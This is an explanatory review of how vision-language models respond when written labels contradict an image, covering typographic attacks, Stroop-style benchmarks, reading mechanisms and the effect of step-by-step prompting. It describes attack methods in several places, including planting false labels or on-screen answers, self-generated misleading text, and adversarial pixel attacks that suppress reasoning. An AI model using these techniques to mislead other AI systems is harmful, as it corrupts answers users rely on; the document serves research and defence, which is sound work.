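# Step-by-step reasoning in vision-language models when written text contradicts the image

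## What text–image conflict is and how it is measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, for example to describe photographs, read receipts or answer questions about camera images. Text–image conflict arises when written text names one thing and the image shows another. The standard example is an apple with a handwritten note that reads "iPod".

The example goes back to Goh's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image but doesn't generate text. CLIP classified the apple with the note as an iPod, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, and classified a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture. Researchers call this a typographic attack, though the same problem can arise without an attacker,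 for example when a jar still has last year's label on it.

A model that writes sentences can respond to the apple in four ways. It can name the object ("an apple"), name the label ("an iPod"), report both ("an apple with a note saying iPod"), or produce something that matches neither. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, sorted answers into these four categories for the Stroop task. In that task, people try to name the ink colour of a colour word, and they slow down and make mistakes when the two differ (RED in blue ink, say). Ten words in ten inks gave 100 images, and in 90 of them word and ink disagreed. The models went wrong in quite different ways. Kosmos-2 never reported the ink. BLIP-2 named both word and ink on 31.1% of the conflicting images, GIT's answers matched neither on 18.9%, and LLaVA gave the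 ink on 54.4%. An accuracy score alone hides most of these differences, and computing one requires deciding how to score answers that report both, which for the apple is arguably the best response.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A connector converts those into tokens, the units a language model works on. The language model then processes these image tokens together with the question's tokens and writes its answer one token at a time, at each step computing a probability for every possible next token. Many of these systems use CLIP or a closely related model as the encoder, as *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) points out, so the weakness behind the iPod mistake can originate in the encoder.

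A chain of thought ("the chain") is text that the model writes before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so the chain may lead the model to correct a false label or to justify it. For example, a model choosing between "apple" and "iPod" may correct the false label "iPod" if its chain opens with "a round red object with a stem", but justify it if the chain opens with "the note identifies this as an iPod".

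### Rendered text and accompanying text

Text that contradicts an image can be either rendered or accompanying. Rendered text, such as a label, a sign, or a caption laid over a photograph, is part of the image's pixels. Accompanying text, such as a hint, a description, or an encyclopedia entry retrieved by a search system, is supplied in the prompt alongside the image. The difference affects a model much more than a person reading a screen, because accompanying text enters the language model directly as tokens, complete and legible, whereas rendered text must first pass through the vision encoder with the rest of the image.

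Several results show that presenting text as tokens and presenting it as an image aren't interchangeable, even when nothing conflicts. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared the same content in both forms. When given the image, models often produced different and frequently worse answers, wrote much shorter outputs, and skipped step-by-step calculation. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) identified legibility as a key bottleneck but concluded that a broader mismatch remains between words as tokens and words as pixels.

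In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) chose one wrong answer for each question about a video and put it either in the prompt or in text on the screen. On the visual questions of MMA-Bench, a test with 49 possible labels, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the planted answer 58.69% of the time when it was in the prompt and 50.34% when it was on screen. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview gave it less often for the prompt (1.91%) than for the screen (5.80%). On the multiple-choice questions of WorldSense, on-screen text misled Gemini 3.7 Flash more often than prompt text did (56.72% against 53.82%), but misled Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview less often (41.01% against 46.56%). A result about misleading captions in a prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold for misleading labels in a photograph, because which of the two misleads more may depend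 on the model.

### Two numbers and a baseline

A conflict trial is a test item in which the text names something other than what the image shows. Most studies pair such items with agreeing ones, where the text is correct, and report the congruency effect:

$$\text{congruency effect} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{agreeing}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{conflict}}$$

The label-following rate looks at the conflict trials alone:

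$$\text{label-following rate} = \frac{\text{conflict trials answered with the text's wrong option}}{\text{all conflict trials}}$$

A hypothetical example shows why both are useful. Suppose we test two models on the same 100 objects, once with no text, once with a true label, and once with a false label.

| Invented results, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No text: correct | 96 | 64 |
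| True label: correct | 98 | 98 |
| False label: correct | 60 | 60 |
| False label: names the label | 37 | 8 |
| False label: some other wrong answer | 3 | 32 |

Both models have a congruency effect of 98 − 60 = 38 percentage points, but their label-following rates are 37% for A and 8% for B. The clean-image accuracies in the first row explain this difference. Model A recognises nearly all the objects when there is no text, and false labels lower its accuracy by 36 points. Model B fails to recognise about a third of the objects without text. True labels raise its accuracy from 64% to 98%, while false labels lower it only to 60%. Without the clean-image baseline, the models would appear equally vulnerable, because the two accuracies with text don't separate the harm done by false labels from the help given by true ones.

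The label-following rate also needs a baseline. On a four-option question, a model that can't identify what the image shows will sometimes choose the label's option by chance, so the rate should be compared with how often the model chooses that option when the text is absent.

The wording of the question also affects the measured error rate. Teker and colleagues asked their models "What color is the word in this image?" and describe the phrasing as deliberately underspecified. For the word BLUE in red ink, "blue" is a defensible reading of that question, yet they counted the ink colour as correct. When they tested Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on the conflicting images, a short request for the ink colour got 60.0% right, and a longer one that told the model to ignore the written word got 31.1%. Across nine further phrasings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Because accuracy varies so much with the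 prompt, an error rate from a single ambiguous question is weak evidence of which source the model favours. "What object is this?" is a better question, while "What object is this, whatever the note says?" tests whether an explicit warning helps.

As a control, Teker and colleagues also tested CLIP with the letters of each colour word scrambled into a nonsense string, keeping the font, size, position and ink the same. CLIP's best-scoring caption matched the ink about 78% of the time with scrambled words and roughly 20% with real ones, so the interference comes mostly from the word's meaning rather than from the presence of letters.

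### How large the effect is

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the Stroop design from coloured words to photographs. All its conflicts are within the image, so any text involved is rendered there. For example, an image generator produced a picture of a car, added the words "This is a truck", and then replaced them with "This is a car" in the same font and position, so that the conflicting and agreeing versions differ only in their wording. Other items showed a picture with a misleading adjective (a fancy cake labelled "plain"), an arrow or letter surrounded by distracting ones, or an animal in the wrong habitat.

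The study by Wang and colleagues covers 4,410 tasks and 47 models. On items with a single conflict, mean accuracy was 0.852 when the cues agreed and 0.567 when they clashed, a congruency effect of 0.285. On "squared" items, which add a second conflict, accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.297. For words or sentences laid over objects, the drop was 0.20 to 0.24.

The paper's appendix breaks these results down by task and reports smaller drops of 0.15 to 0.17 for overlaid text. For text that the generator had worked into the object's surface, the drop was 0.013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The breakdown is also inconsistent with the headline average, because every single-conflict row in the appendix has an agreeing accuracy above 0.852, and no weighting of those rows can produce that average. The task count is odd too, since the three photographic categories alone add up to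 4,410 and leave no room for the classic tasks. The direction of the effect is still the same in nearly every model, but its size is uncertain, and the lower figures are probably safer to quote for false labels on objects. Misleading adjectives caused a drop of 0.409 in the appendix, far more than misleading nouns, perhaps because it is less clear from a picture whether a cake is plain or fancy than whether it is a cake.

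Wang and colleagues also asked models to read the text in the same images instead of naming the object. Models averaged 0.820 on reading and 0.721 on naming, and 35 of the 47 were clearly better at reading. This fits a general tendency to favour text, though reading might simply be the easier task.

In the paper's title, "computation" means model size, measured in parameters. Among models of 1 to 110 billion parameters, the larger ones had smaller congruency effects on the classic tasks, which contain a single conflict. On the squared versions, the larger models scored above chance when cues agreed and below chance when they clashed, while the smaller ones performed at chance in both cases. Wang and colleagues liken model size to the time a person has to process a Stroop item before responding. Because the study compares large models with small ones, it gives no reason to expect that the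 same model will resolve more conflicts if it writes more before answering, even though a longer chain of thought might seem a closer match for human processing time.

### Real labels, and newer models

Computer-drawn overlays leave open whether ordinary handwriting has the same effect. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, answered this with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. Nine people took the pictures with their own phones, in homes, shops and streets. For every photograph there is a clean twin, in which a patch of the note's own colour covers the writing, and a synthetic twin with the word typed back in. The models had to pick between the object and the written word:

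| Model | Clean twin, % correct | Handwritten false label, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 |
| LLaVA 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.88 | 71.01 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.09 | 39.50 |

With two options, practically every error means the model followed the label, so the last row corresponds to a label-following rate of about 60%, and accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing. The clean column shows that all of these models can recognize the objects, which rules out poor recognition as the explanation. However, there is no condition in which the label agrees with the image, so the gap between the columns measures the harm from a false label and isn't a congruency effect in the sense above.

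The LLaVA models share a CLIP vision encoder that did very badly on these photographs when tested alone (33.85%), yet the 34B version resists the labels far better than the 13B one. This suggests that a stronger language model can make more use of the object and less of the note, even with the same encoder, though the Llama row shows that size is no guarantee. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that their own tests ranked as safer, and found no clear gain. If the language model resolves some of the conflict, a chain of thought could conceivably help. SCAM didn't test this, because its prompt demanded only a single letter.

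Chen and Ghadiyaram tested several models from 2026, which are newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With misleading words on screen, attack success against Gemini 3.7 Flash on WorldSense rose to 56.72%, from a baseline of 9.53%. The baseline is the share of answers to untouched videos that already matched the wrong option by chance. The 43.41% given in their abstract is the success rate for misleading speech, where a synthetic voice in the video's soundtrack says "The answer is" and then reads out a wrong option.

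On MMA-Bench's visual questions, the same model gave the on-screen wrong answer only 2.60% of the time. Both numbers are for rendered text, and they differ by a factor of twenty. When nothing interferes, Gemini 3.7 Flash gets 97.25% of those MMA-Bench questions right but only 69.27% of the WorldSense ones, so on WorldSense it often has weaker evidence to weigh against the text. The planted speech also differed between the two tests, naming a kind of object on MMA-Bench and asserting an answer on WorldSense. Misleading text can still sway recent models, but mostly when the question is hard or the text looks like an answer to it. A false name on a plain object now rarely misleads the best models.

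### When the text deserves to win

*Dyslexify* (2025) makes CLIP less likely to follow written labels by switching off the attention heads that carry information about written words. Accuracy on a typographic version of an image-recognition test improved by up to 22.06%, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%. The method is meant for settings where manipulation is a bigger concern than losing the ability to read, and it may be the right choice there. But it would be a bad general goal, because text is sometimes the better evidence. The label on a medicine bottle is a far better guide to the contents than the look of the pills, and a model that went by the pills would make the opposite mistake from the one in the apple example.

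What one wants is for the model to give each source the weight it deserves, and Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, have a way of making that precise. They borrow the ideal observer from research on human perception, a hypothetical reasoner that combines two independent cues by Bayes' rule. Let L be the log-odds of the text's claim against the image's answer, and L₀ its value when the model has neither image nor text. The shift s that a source produces is the distance it moves L away from L₀. With I for the image and T for the text, an ideal observer satisfies

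$$s_{I+T} = s_I + s_T, \qquad \text{where } s_X = L_X - L_0$$

In words, the shift produced by both sources together equals the sum of the shifts each produces alone. In the apple example, assuming no prior leaning, if the picture alone favours "apple" by 20 to 1 and the note alone favours "iPod" by 5 to 1, the two together should favour "apple" by 4 to 1. If the picture is blurred until it favours "apple" by only 2 to 1, the picture and the same note together should favour "iPod" by 2.5 to 1. A label-following rate counts both cases the same way, although following the text is an error in the first and correct reasoning in the second.

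Basavaraj and Chandel measured each term on 2,000 items, using blank grey images for "no image", and estimated how much weight each model gave to the two shifts. An ideal observer gives each shift a weight of 1. The conflicting text came in accompanying short documents like those a search system retrieves, and the models answered without writing a chain of thought.

| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text ÷ image |
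|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

Two of the four models overweight the text, one clearly underweights it, and Qwen2-VL comes close to balance. The method is limited because it takes each model's own reading of the text as given. A model that accepts any document when it has no image will have a very large text shift, but it still passes the test if it adds that shift correctly. Comparison with the ideal observer therefore tests how a model combines its sources, but not whether it accepts one of them too readily to begin with.

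They also identified a confound that affects most conflict studies. A model that answers "iPod" may already have been inclined towards that answer. So they matched items into flipped pairs, in which the first image shows A with a document claiming B and the second shows B with a document claiming A. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text in both halves of 40.9% of the pairs. In another 40.6%, it gave the same answer both times, although the text supported that answer in only one half. Testing in only one direction could make this look like deference to the text.

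A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better, but by less than one might expect. On 500 of the items, it was right 96.8% of the time with a correct document and 60.2% with a false one, a congruency effect of nearly 37 points. When the document was false, 33.8% of its answers repeated the false claim.

Basavaraj and Chandel then tried a simple fix for their four open models. They asked each question with and without the document, and if the answers differed, they used the one based on the image alone. This raised accuracy by 19 to 44 points when the document was false, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points when the document was right and the image was heavily blurred.

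## How words in the image become words in the reasoning

In the photograph of the apple, the "iPod" note is at first only a few image tokens among many. If the model mentions the note in its reasoning, the label can also influence the answer as language tokens. But the model can then compare the written word with the fruit, so transcribing the note might hurt or help.

### From pixels to a transcription

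Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which let the model use information from other tokens when it processes a given token. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes a group of heads that focus on image patches containing characters and help the model write those characters out. The paper calls them OCR (optical character recognition) heads and hypothesises that they work independently of the heads that copy words from the prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found instead that the two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, two families of open models, and concluded that reading text in an image reuses a general mechanism for finding and copying. If so, a model writes out "iPod" from a note in the image in much the same way as it copies the word from the prompt.

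Objects can also enter the chain of reasoning. According to *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), the heads that read words can also help describe what textless image tokens represent. But the model needs a name for the object. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match shapes and faces much better when they can name them, and otherwise fall back on unreliable, partly invented descriptions. A model can easily name an apple, but for an unfamiliar machine part, the label may be the only usable word in the picture.

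Transcription is usually accurate. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.29% of words wrong when copying ordinary English text from an image. Scrambling the text raised the error rate by about two percentage points, and telling the model not to correct anything roughly halved that increase. So if a model transcribes a legible label at all, the label will normally appear in the reasoning as written.

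### Words that a model reads but doesn't use

A model may read a word correctly without using it to answer. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) measured this gap with text that was useful evidence rather than a false label. For each of 300 questions, Shi rendered the passages containing the answer as an image. Each model then answered from the original text, from the image, and from its own transcript with the image removed.

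Shi counts a question as recognised if the correct answer appears word for word in another transcript that the model made separately. On the recognised questions,

$$\text{read–use gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{own transcript}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{image}}$$

With characters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the answer on 84% of questions. On those, it was right 70.8% of the time from the original text, 66.4% from its own transcript and 55.7% from the image, a gap of 10.7 points between transcript and image. All six instruct models had a gap, ranging from 7.1 to 14.0 points, and it was no smaller in larger models. From the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to the 32-billion one, recognition rose from 62% to 88%, but the gap stayed above 10 points. Most wrong answers were other names from the same passage, so misreading wasn't the main problem.

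A possible explanation is how late the characters become words inside the model. Shi used the logit lens, which shows what words the model would output from its internal state at an earlier layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the words drawn in the image became decodable only from layer 24 and reached half their peak at layer 30. By then, 81% of the image's contribution to the answer had already been made. Transcribed text enters as words at the first layer, so a label might well affect the answer more when it is written in the reasoning than when it appears only in the image.

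The timing alone doesn't prove this explanation. When Shi transplanted the image tokens' later states into earlier layers, accuracy fell by at least 1.8 points with every combination tried. Transplanting may itself be disruptive, but the experiment doesn't support the explanation.

The gap also depends on text size, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it shrank to 3.8 points at 24 pixels per character. Transcribing a word written in large letters on a sticky note may therefore add little to the influence it already has as an image, while transcribing small print on a package may add more.

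The content of the added words matters more than their number. On 180 of the questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.9% when answering directly and 57.8% when Shi started the model's response with its own transcript. The score was 51.7% with an equally long run of dots and 45.6% with a transcript from a different question. So irrelevant text at the start of the response lowered the score, even though the right evidence was still in view. On recognised questions, asking the model to transcribe first added 7.6 points, whereas asking it to reason freely before answering added only 3.0, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

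On whole documents, Shi found that the gap was a good predictor of which of eight models gained most from reading their own transcripts instead of the page images (a rank correlation of 0.86), but a registered rule failed to predict whether a model would gain at all. ALOUD, a method built on the finding, locates the relevant pages at low resolution, enlarges and transcribes them, and answers from the transcript. On documents compressed about fivefold into images, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 27.7% to 54.8%, compared with 58.5% when the model read the original text.

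### What thinking models write down

None of the four open thinking models that Shi tested had a gap clearly above zero, apparently because they transcribe without being asked. In 87% of the chains from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 88% of those from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, at least six consecutive words matched the model's own transcript. To see what happens without this, Shi filled in an empty chain, so that the models had to answer at once:

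| Model | Chain | Correct from image, % | Correct from own transcript, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | normal | 69.9 | 68.4 | −1.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | empty | 51.5 | 62.8 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | normal | 63.8 | 69.8 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | empty | 46.2 | 59.3 | +13.1 |

Without a chain, both models fell back to roughly the level of the instruct models. They also lost 6 and 10 points when answering from a transcript, where there was nothing to transcribe, so the chain must do more than transcribe. The size of the change is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the gap with and without thinking overlap, widely in Qwen's case.

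Shi then edited the models' own chains and gave them back to the models. The two models scored 67.9% and 67.5% with the full chain, and about 52% with an empty one. They still scored 62.7% and 64.4% when the chain kept only the words of the answer, which were 2 to 3% of its length. When the chain kept the quoted evidence but with the answer deleted from it, they scored 52.8% and 50.3%, no better than with an empty chain. Deleting the answer from the reasoning lowered the scores just as much.

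Shi concludes that the benefit of thinking depends on the chain containing the answer in words. But the edited chain kept the answer that the model had already reached by thinking normally, so the test can't show that reaching it took no reasoning. Better evidence comes from giving the models an empty chain and a transcript written before they had seen the question. This recovered 71% and 65% of the benefit without any reasoning about the question.

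### Whether the model checks what is in its chain

If written words affect the answer this strongly, a false one could mislead the model. Shi tested this by replacing the chain with a single name or number, either the correct answer or a wrong one of the same kind, taken from the model's own transcript of the passage. GLM adopted the correct answer 90% of the time and the wrong one 23%. For Qwen the figures were 94% and 37%.

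A model that simply repeated whatever its chain contained would have adopted both words equally often. Both occur in the image, so checking for their presence could not have told them apart either. Something must have indicated which word answers the question, and Shi takes this to be a check against the image. The correct answer also helped on questions where the models' own thinking had failed. GLM gave it 69.4% of the time when it was in the chain and 17.7% when the chain was empty, and Qwen 81.1% and 18.9%.

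Some of the difference may come from the question rather than the image. In a related test, instruct models given four candidate answers but no passage chose correctly 63 to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The prefilling test always included the image, so it doesn't show whether the models checked the passage or judged which name sounded right. The check is also far from complete, since replacing an empty chain with one containing the wrong word lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 39.6% for GLM and from 52.5% to 35.0% for Qwen.

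The result is less reassuring for false labels, because the passages in Shi's images were the evidence that the questions asked about, and a model could succeed by finding the right words in them. On the apple photograph, looking for "iPod" in the image would confirm the false label. To reject it, the model has to compare the word with the object, and Shi's test had no object. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) describes a model that reported "a person cutting metal" because of false text overlaid on a video of someone securing wooden beams.

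In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested more directly whether models check their reasoning against a scene, though with spatial relations instead of labels. In one experiment, seven open instruct models answered left-or-right questions about 151 photographs without legible text. Mirroring a photograph reverses the correct answer. When the models answered directly, mirroring moved their answers by 69.6 points on average, where 100 would mean that the answer always follows the image. Zhang then let each model write a chain, removed its concluding sentence, and kept the rest fixed while mirroring the photograph. The effect of mirroring dropped to 3.4 points.

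A model that sticks to its argument after someone has swapped the image isn't necessarily at fault. The 125 cases in which the model had written a false relation about the original photograph are more telling, because it didn't use the image to correct any of them. Models can lose attention to the image over long chains, but that doesn't explain this result, since these chains were short and showing the image again afterwards recovered at most 0.8 points in a wider set of spatial questions.

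This seems to conflict with Shi's finding that thinking models reject most wrong words. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking appears in both studies, so the type of model doesn't explain the difference. It adopted 37% of Shi's wrong answers, but in Zhang's drawn scenes of overlapping shapes, its final answer agreed with 98% of the false relations in its own chains. A likelier explanation is where the words came from. Shi inserted only a name, and avoided any that the model had itself given as an answer. Zhang's models had written full sentences based on what they took the image to show. A check may work well on words the model wouldn't have chosen but poorly on its own mistakes. If so, the result for the apple depends on whether the model only quotes the note ("there is a note that says iPod") or has already accepted it ("this is an iPod").

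Some newer models do recheck the image. After each model had written a correct sentence about a picture, Zhang replaced the picture with one that contradicted the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with reasoning switched off, followed their own text. Claude and GPT reasoned again before giving the final answer, but Gemini's output doesn't show whether it did. Models may therefore need to reason again after writing a claim in order to recheck it against the image.

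### When an image gets almost no reasoning

This assumes that the model writes out its reasoning, which it often doesn't do when given images. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters when problems were given as text and 32 when the problems were rendered as images. The average for Pixtral-12B, another open model, fell from 115 to 23. The prompt asked for markup around the answer, so a 32-character response has little room for reasoning.

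The mix of errors changed in a way consistent with missing steps. In a sample of 4,195 errors, calculation errors rose from 11.1% of errors on text to 16.7% on images, and format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed.

Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of school maths problems when they were presented as text, but only 30.71% when they were presented as images. When it transcribed each image in one pass and solved the transcript in another, it reached 94.77%, so it could read the problems. To close this gap, the researchers collected the model's solutions to the text problems, kept those that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned it to write the same solutions when given the problems as images. Accuracy on images rose to 92.72%, with no change to the vision encoder.

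*Reading, Not Thinking* attributes the loss to missing reasoning, whereas Shi found that transcription helped and free reasoning barely did. The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. A maths problem takes several steps after reading, while the answers to Shi's questions are names or numbers already in the passage. Naming a labelled object is closer to Shi's task, because the model only has to choose between two available words, without any calculation.

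The shortening isn't universal. InternVL3.5-8B solved 95.30% of the maths problems in either form, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better with images than with text. Both papers used pictures of text, not photographs of objects. Still, a model that writes 32 characters about a maths problem is unlikely to reason at length about "What object is this?" Turning on a thinking mode may not be enough to make it reason. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Qwen3.5-4B left its thinking empty when asked to transcribe text, even with thinking enabled. Unless someone asks or trains it to reason, a model may answer a question about a labelled photograph without writing any reasoning that could correct or justify the label.

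For existing models, *Reading, Not Thinking* recommends adding an explicit request for step-by-step reasoning to image inputs. This is sensible for maths problems, where all the text is true. But in the photograph of the apple with the "iPod" note, the note is the easiest thing to write down, and a transcript would contain "iPod" and no apple. In Shi's results on real documents, when the evidence was in the pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 14.8 points lower from its transcript, which left them out, than from the page at normal resolution. A request for reasoning will help with a false label only if it also leads the model to describe the object.

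## What step-by-step prompting changes

A prompt such as "think step by step" makes a model write a chain, but it doesn't determine what the chain contains. Given the labelled apple, the model may begin with the fruit on one attempt and with the note on the next. Its probability of answering "apple" is therefore an average over all the chains it might write:

$$P(\text{apple} \mid I, q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid I, q)\; P(\text{apple} \mid c, I, q)$$

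Here I is the image (note included), q is the prompt and c is a possible chain. The first factor is the probability that the model writes that chain, and the second is the probability that it answers "apple" after writing it.

### Two routes to an answer

Nobody can list every possible chain, but two groups are enough to show how a prompt can help or hurt. Suppose that each chain records either the object first or the label first, and let r be the share that record the object first. Then

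$$\text{accuracy} = r \, A_{\text{object}} + (1 - r) \, A_{\text{label}}$$

where the two A terms are the accuracies after each kind of start.

Take an invented model that gets 60% of conflict trials right when it answers directly. When it writes a chain, it gets 90% right after recording the object and 20% right after recording the label. If it records the object first in 70% of its chains, its accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69%, so the prompt helps. If it does so in only 40%, its accuracy is 48%, and it would have done better without the prompt. The break-even point is

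$$r^{*} = \frac{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{label}}}{A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{label}}} = \frac{60 - 20}{90 - 20} \approx 57\%$$

Step-by-step prompting can help one model and hurt another that is equally accurate without it, just because one of them tends to start its reasoning with the object. When text accompanied the image in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a step-by-step condition helped three of six models and hurt the other three.

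The break-even point also depends on the model's direct accuracy, meaning its accuracy without a chain. If the invented model's direct accuracy were 30%, the prompt would help as long as more than about 14% of chains began with the object. If it were 95%, the prompt could only hurt, because even chains that begin with the object lead to the right answer just 90% of the time. GPT-4o already names the object in nearly all of SCAM's labelled photographs, so a strong model has little to gain from a chain on plain objects.

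The calculation assumes that what the chain records causes the difference between 90% and 20%. This would be hard to establish from finished chains, because models probably mention the object first more often when it is easy to recognise. Sorting chains by how they start would therefore partly sort the images by difficulty. Shi's test avoided this by inserting the words, but its images contained text passages and no objects.

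The two groups are also crude, because a chain counts as recording the label first whether it accepts the note or only quotes it.

### Early evidence from images without labels

Researchers first asked, in a setting without labels, whether step-by-step reasoning protects a model from a misleading image. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) changed image pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. They used the model's internals to compute each change so that it would produce a wrong answer.

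Without step-by-step prompting, the attack reduced accuracy on A-OKVQA, a test of everyday visual reasoning, to 0.74% for LLaVA and 0.76% for MiniGPT4-7B. With step-by-step prompting, LLaVA scored 36.22% and MiniGPT4-7B 16.06%. On school science questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 1.13% to 56.96%. The paper calls the benefit marginal, which seems to understate the improvement for LLaVA.

The comparison favours step-by-step reasoning, however, because the researchers attacked only questions that the model had answered correctly with a reasoning chain. Without a chain, MiniGPT4-7B answered only 61.38% of those questions correctly on the unaltered A-OKVQA images. LLaVA also needed fine-tuning before it could write chains, so its results don't show how prompting affects the standard model.

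Wang, Han and colleagues then designed an attack that pushes the model to begin its response with "The answer is", even when the prompt asks for reasoning. Asking for reasoning offers little protection if the model doesn't write any. With such a prompt, the attack cut LLaVA's accuracy from 36.22% to 12.02% on A-OKVQA and from 56.96% to 22.39% on the science questions.

When an attack aimed only at the answer letter succeeded, the step-by-step reasoning also changed in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, the reasoning changed from describing a panda to describing a monkey with sunglasses.

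These results are a poor guide to how false labels affect a model. Invisible noise has no meaning a person could read, and the attack has to keep working through all the text the model writes before its answer. A label is a readable word that the model can copy into its reasoning, so writing more may increase the label's influence.

### Telling the model what to look at

Few studies appear to have tested a plain request to reason step by step about images with false labels. Most of the prompts researchers have tried also tell the model what to look at or describe. For example, *When Prompts Mislead* (2026) pairs eye scans with text that gives a contradictory diagnosis, and its chain-of-thought prompt begins "First, describe the visible lesions step-by-step". If such a prompt helps, the improvement could come from the reasoning or from the instruction to look at the lesions.

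An older experiment partly separates the two. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, printed a wrong answer on each of 1,570 images and asked about objects, colours, numbers of items and everyday knowledge. When asked for an option letter straight away, LLaVA-1.5 got 87.3% right on clean images and 45.2% on those with the wrong answer printed on them.

One alternative prompt told the model to focus on colours, shapes and composition, but still to answer directly. It raised accuracy on labelled images to 57.0%. The most elaborate prompt, which asked for a detailed visual description and then a second, closer look, raised it to 74.0%. The direct-answer prompt produced about two fifths of the total improvement, 11.8 of 28.8 points, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. The elaborate prompt also raised accuracy on clean images, to 92.3%, so some of the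 remaining improvement was a general gain in accuracy rather than resistance to labels.

The gap between clean and labelled images shrank more on colour questions, from 30.0 points to 9.2, than on counting questions, from 34.4 to 20.2. This may be because descriptions usually mention colours but seldom give exact counts. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and none of these prompts simply asked it to reason, so the experiment mainly shows that the instruction about what to look at matters.

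Cheng and colleagues also found that CLIP's encoder keeps information about an object even when the text printed on it is wrong, which helps explain why prompts can work. CLIP does badly when it has to choose between "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog" for a cat with "dog" printed on it. When they added captions that mention both, such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on top, accuracy improved by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one. None of the original captions mentioned both the object and the word, but a vision-language model that reasons step by step can write down both.

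### One prompt on four models

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) gives the clearest comparison across newer models, although the paper is about a different defence. It uses artifact-aware prompting as a baseline, which asks the model to inspect the image for suspicious text or logos and then answer using what it finds. The model looks at the label before answering, but the prompt has already cast doubt on it.

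In all these tests, the false text is in the image, not the prompt. The table gives accuracy without and with step-by-step prompting for SCAM's handwritten notes, for self-generated text, and for all 8,558 attacked items, which include two further sets. The self-generated items follow *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), in which a vision-language model itself proposes the misleading text. This attack is more effective than choosing a wrong category at random.

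| Model | Handwritten notes, % | Self-generated text, % | All items, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 → 96.6 | 17.1 → 19.0 | 46.8 → 52.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 → 86.9 | 11.3 → 14.4 | 43.8 → 46.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 → 89.4 | 4.5 → 10.7 | 33.2 → 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 → 99.7 | 54.8 → 50.8 | 72.7 → 71.9 |

On the same photographs, the step-by-step prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by about 7 points and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 6. Overall, InternVL3.5, the least accurate model without the prompt, gained the most, and GPT-4.1-mini, the most accurate, was the only one to lose accuracy. The break-even calculation predicts this pattern, but four models aren't enough to confirm it.

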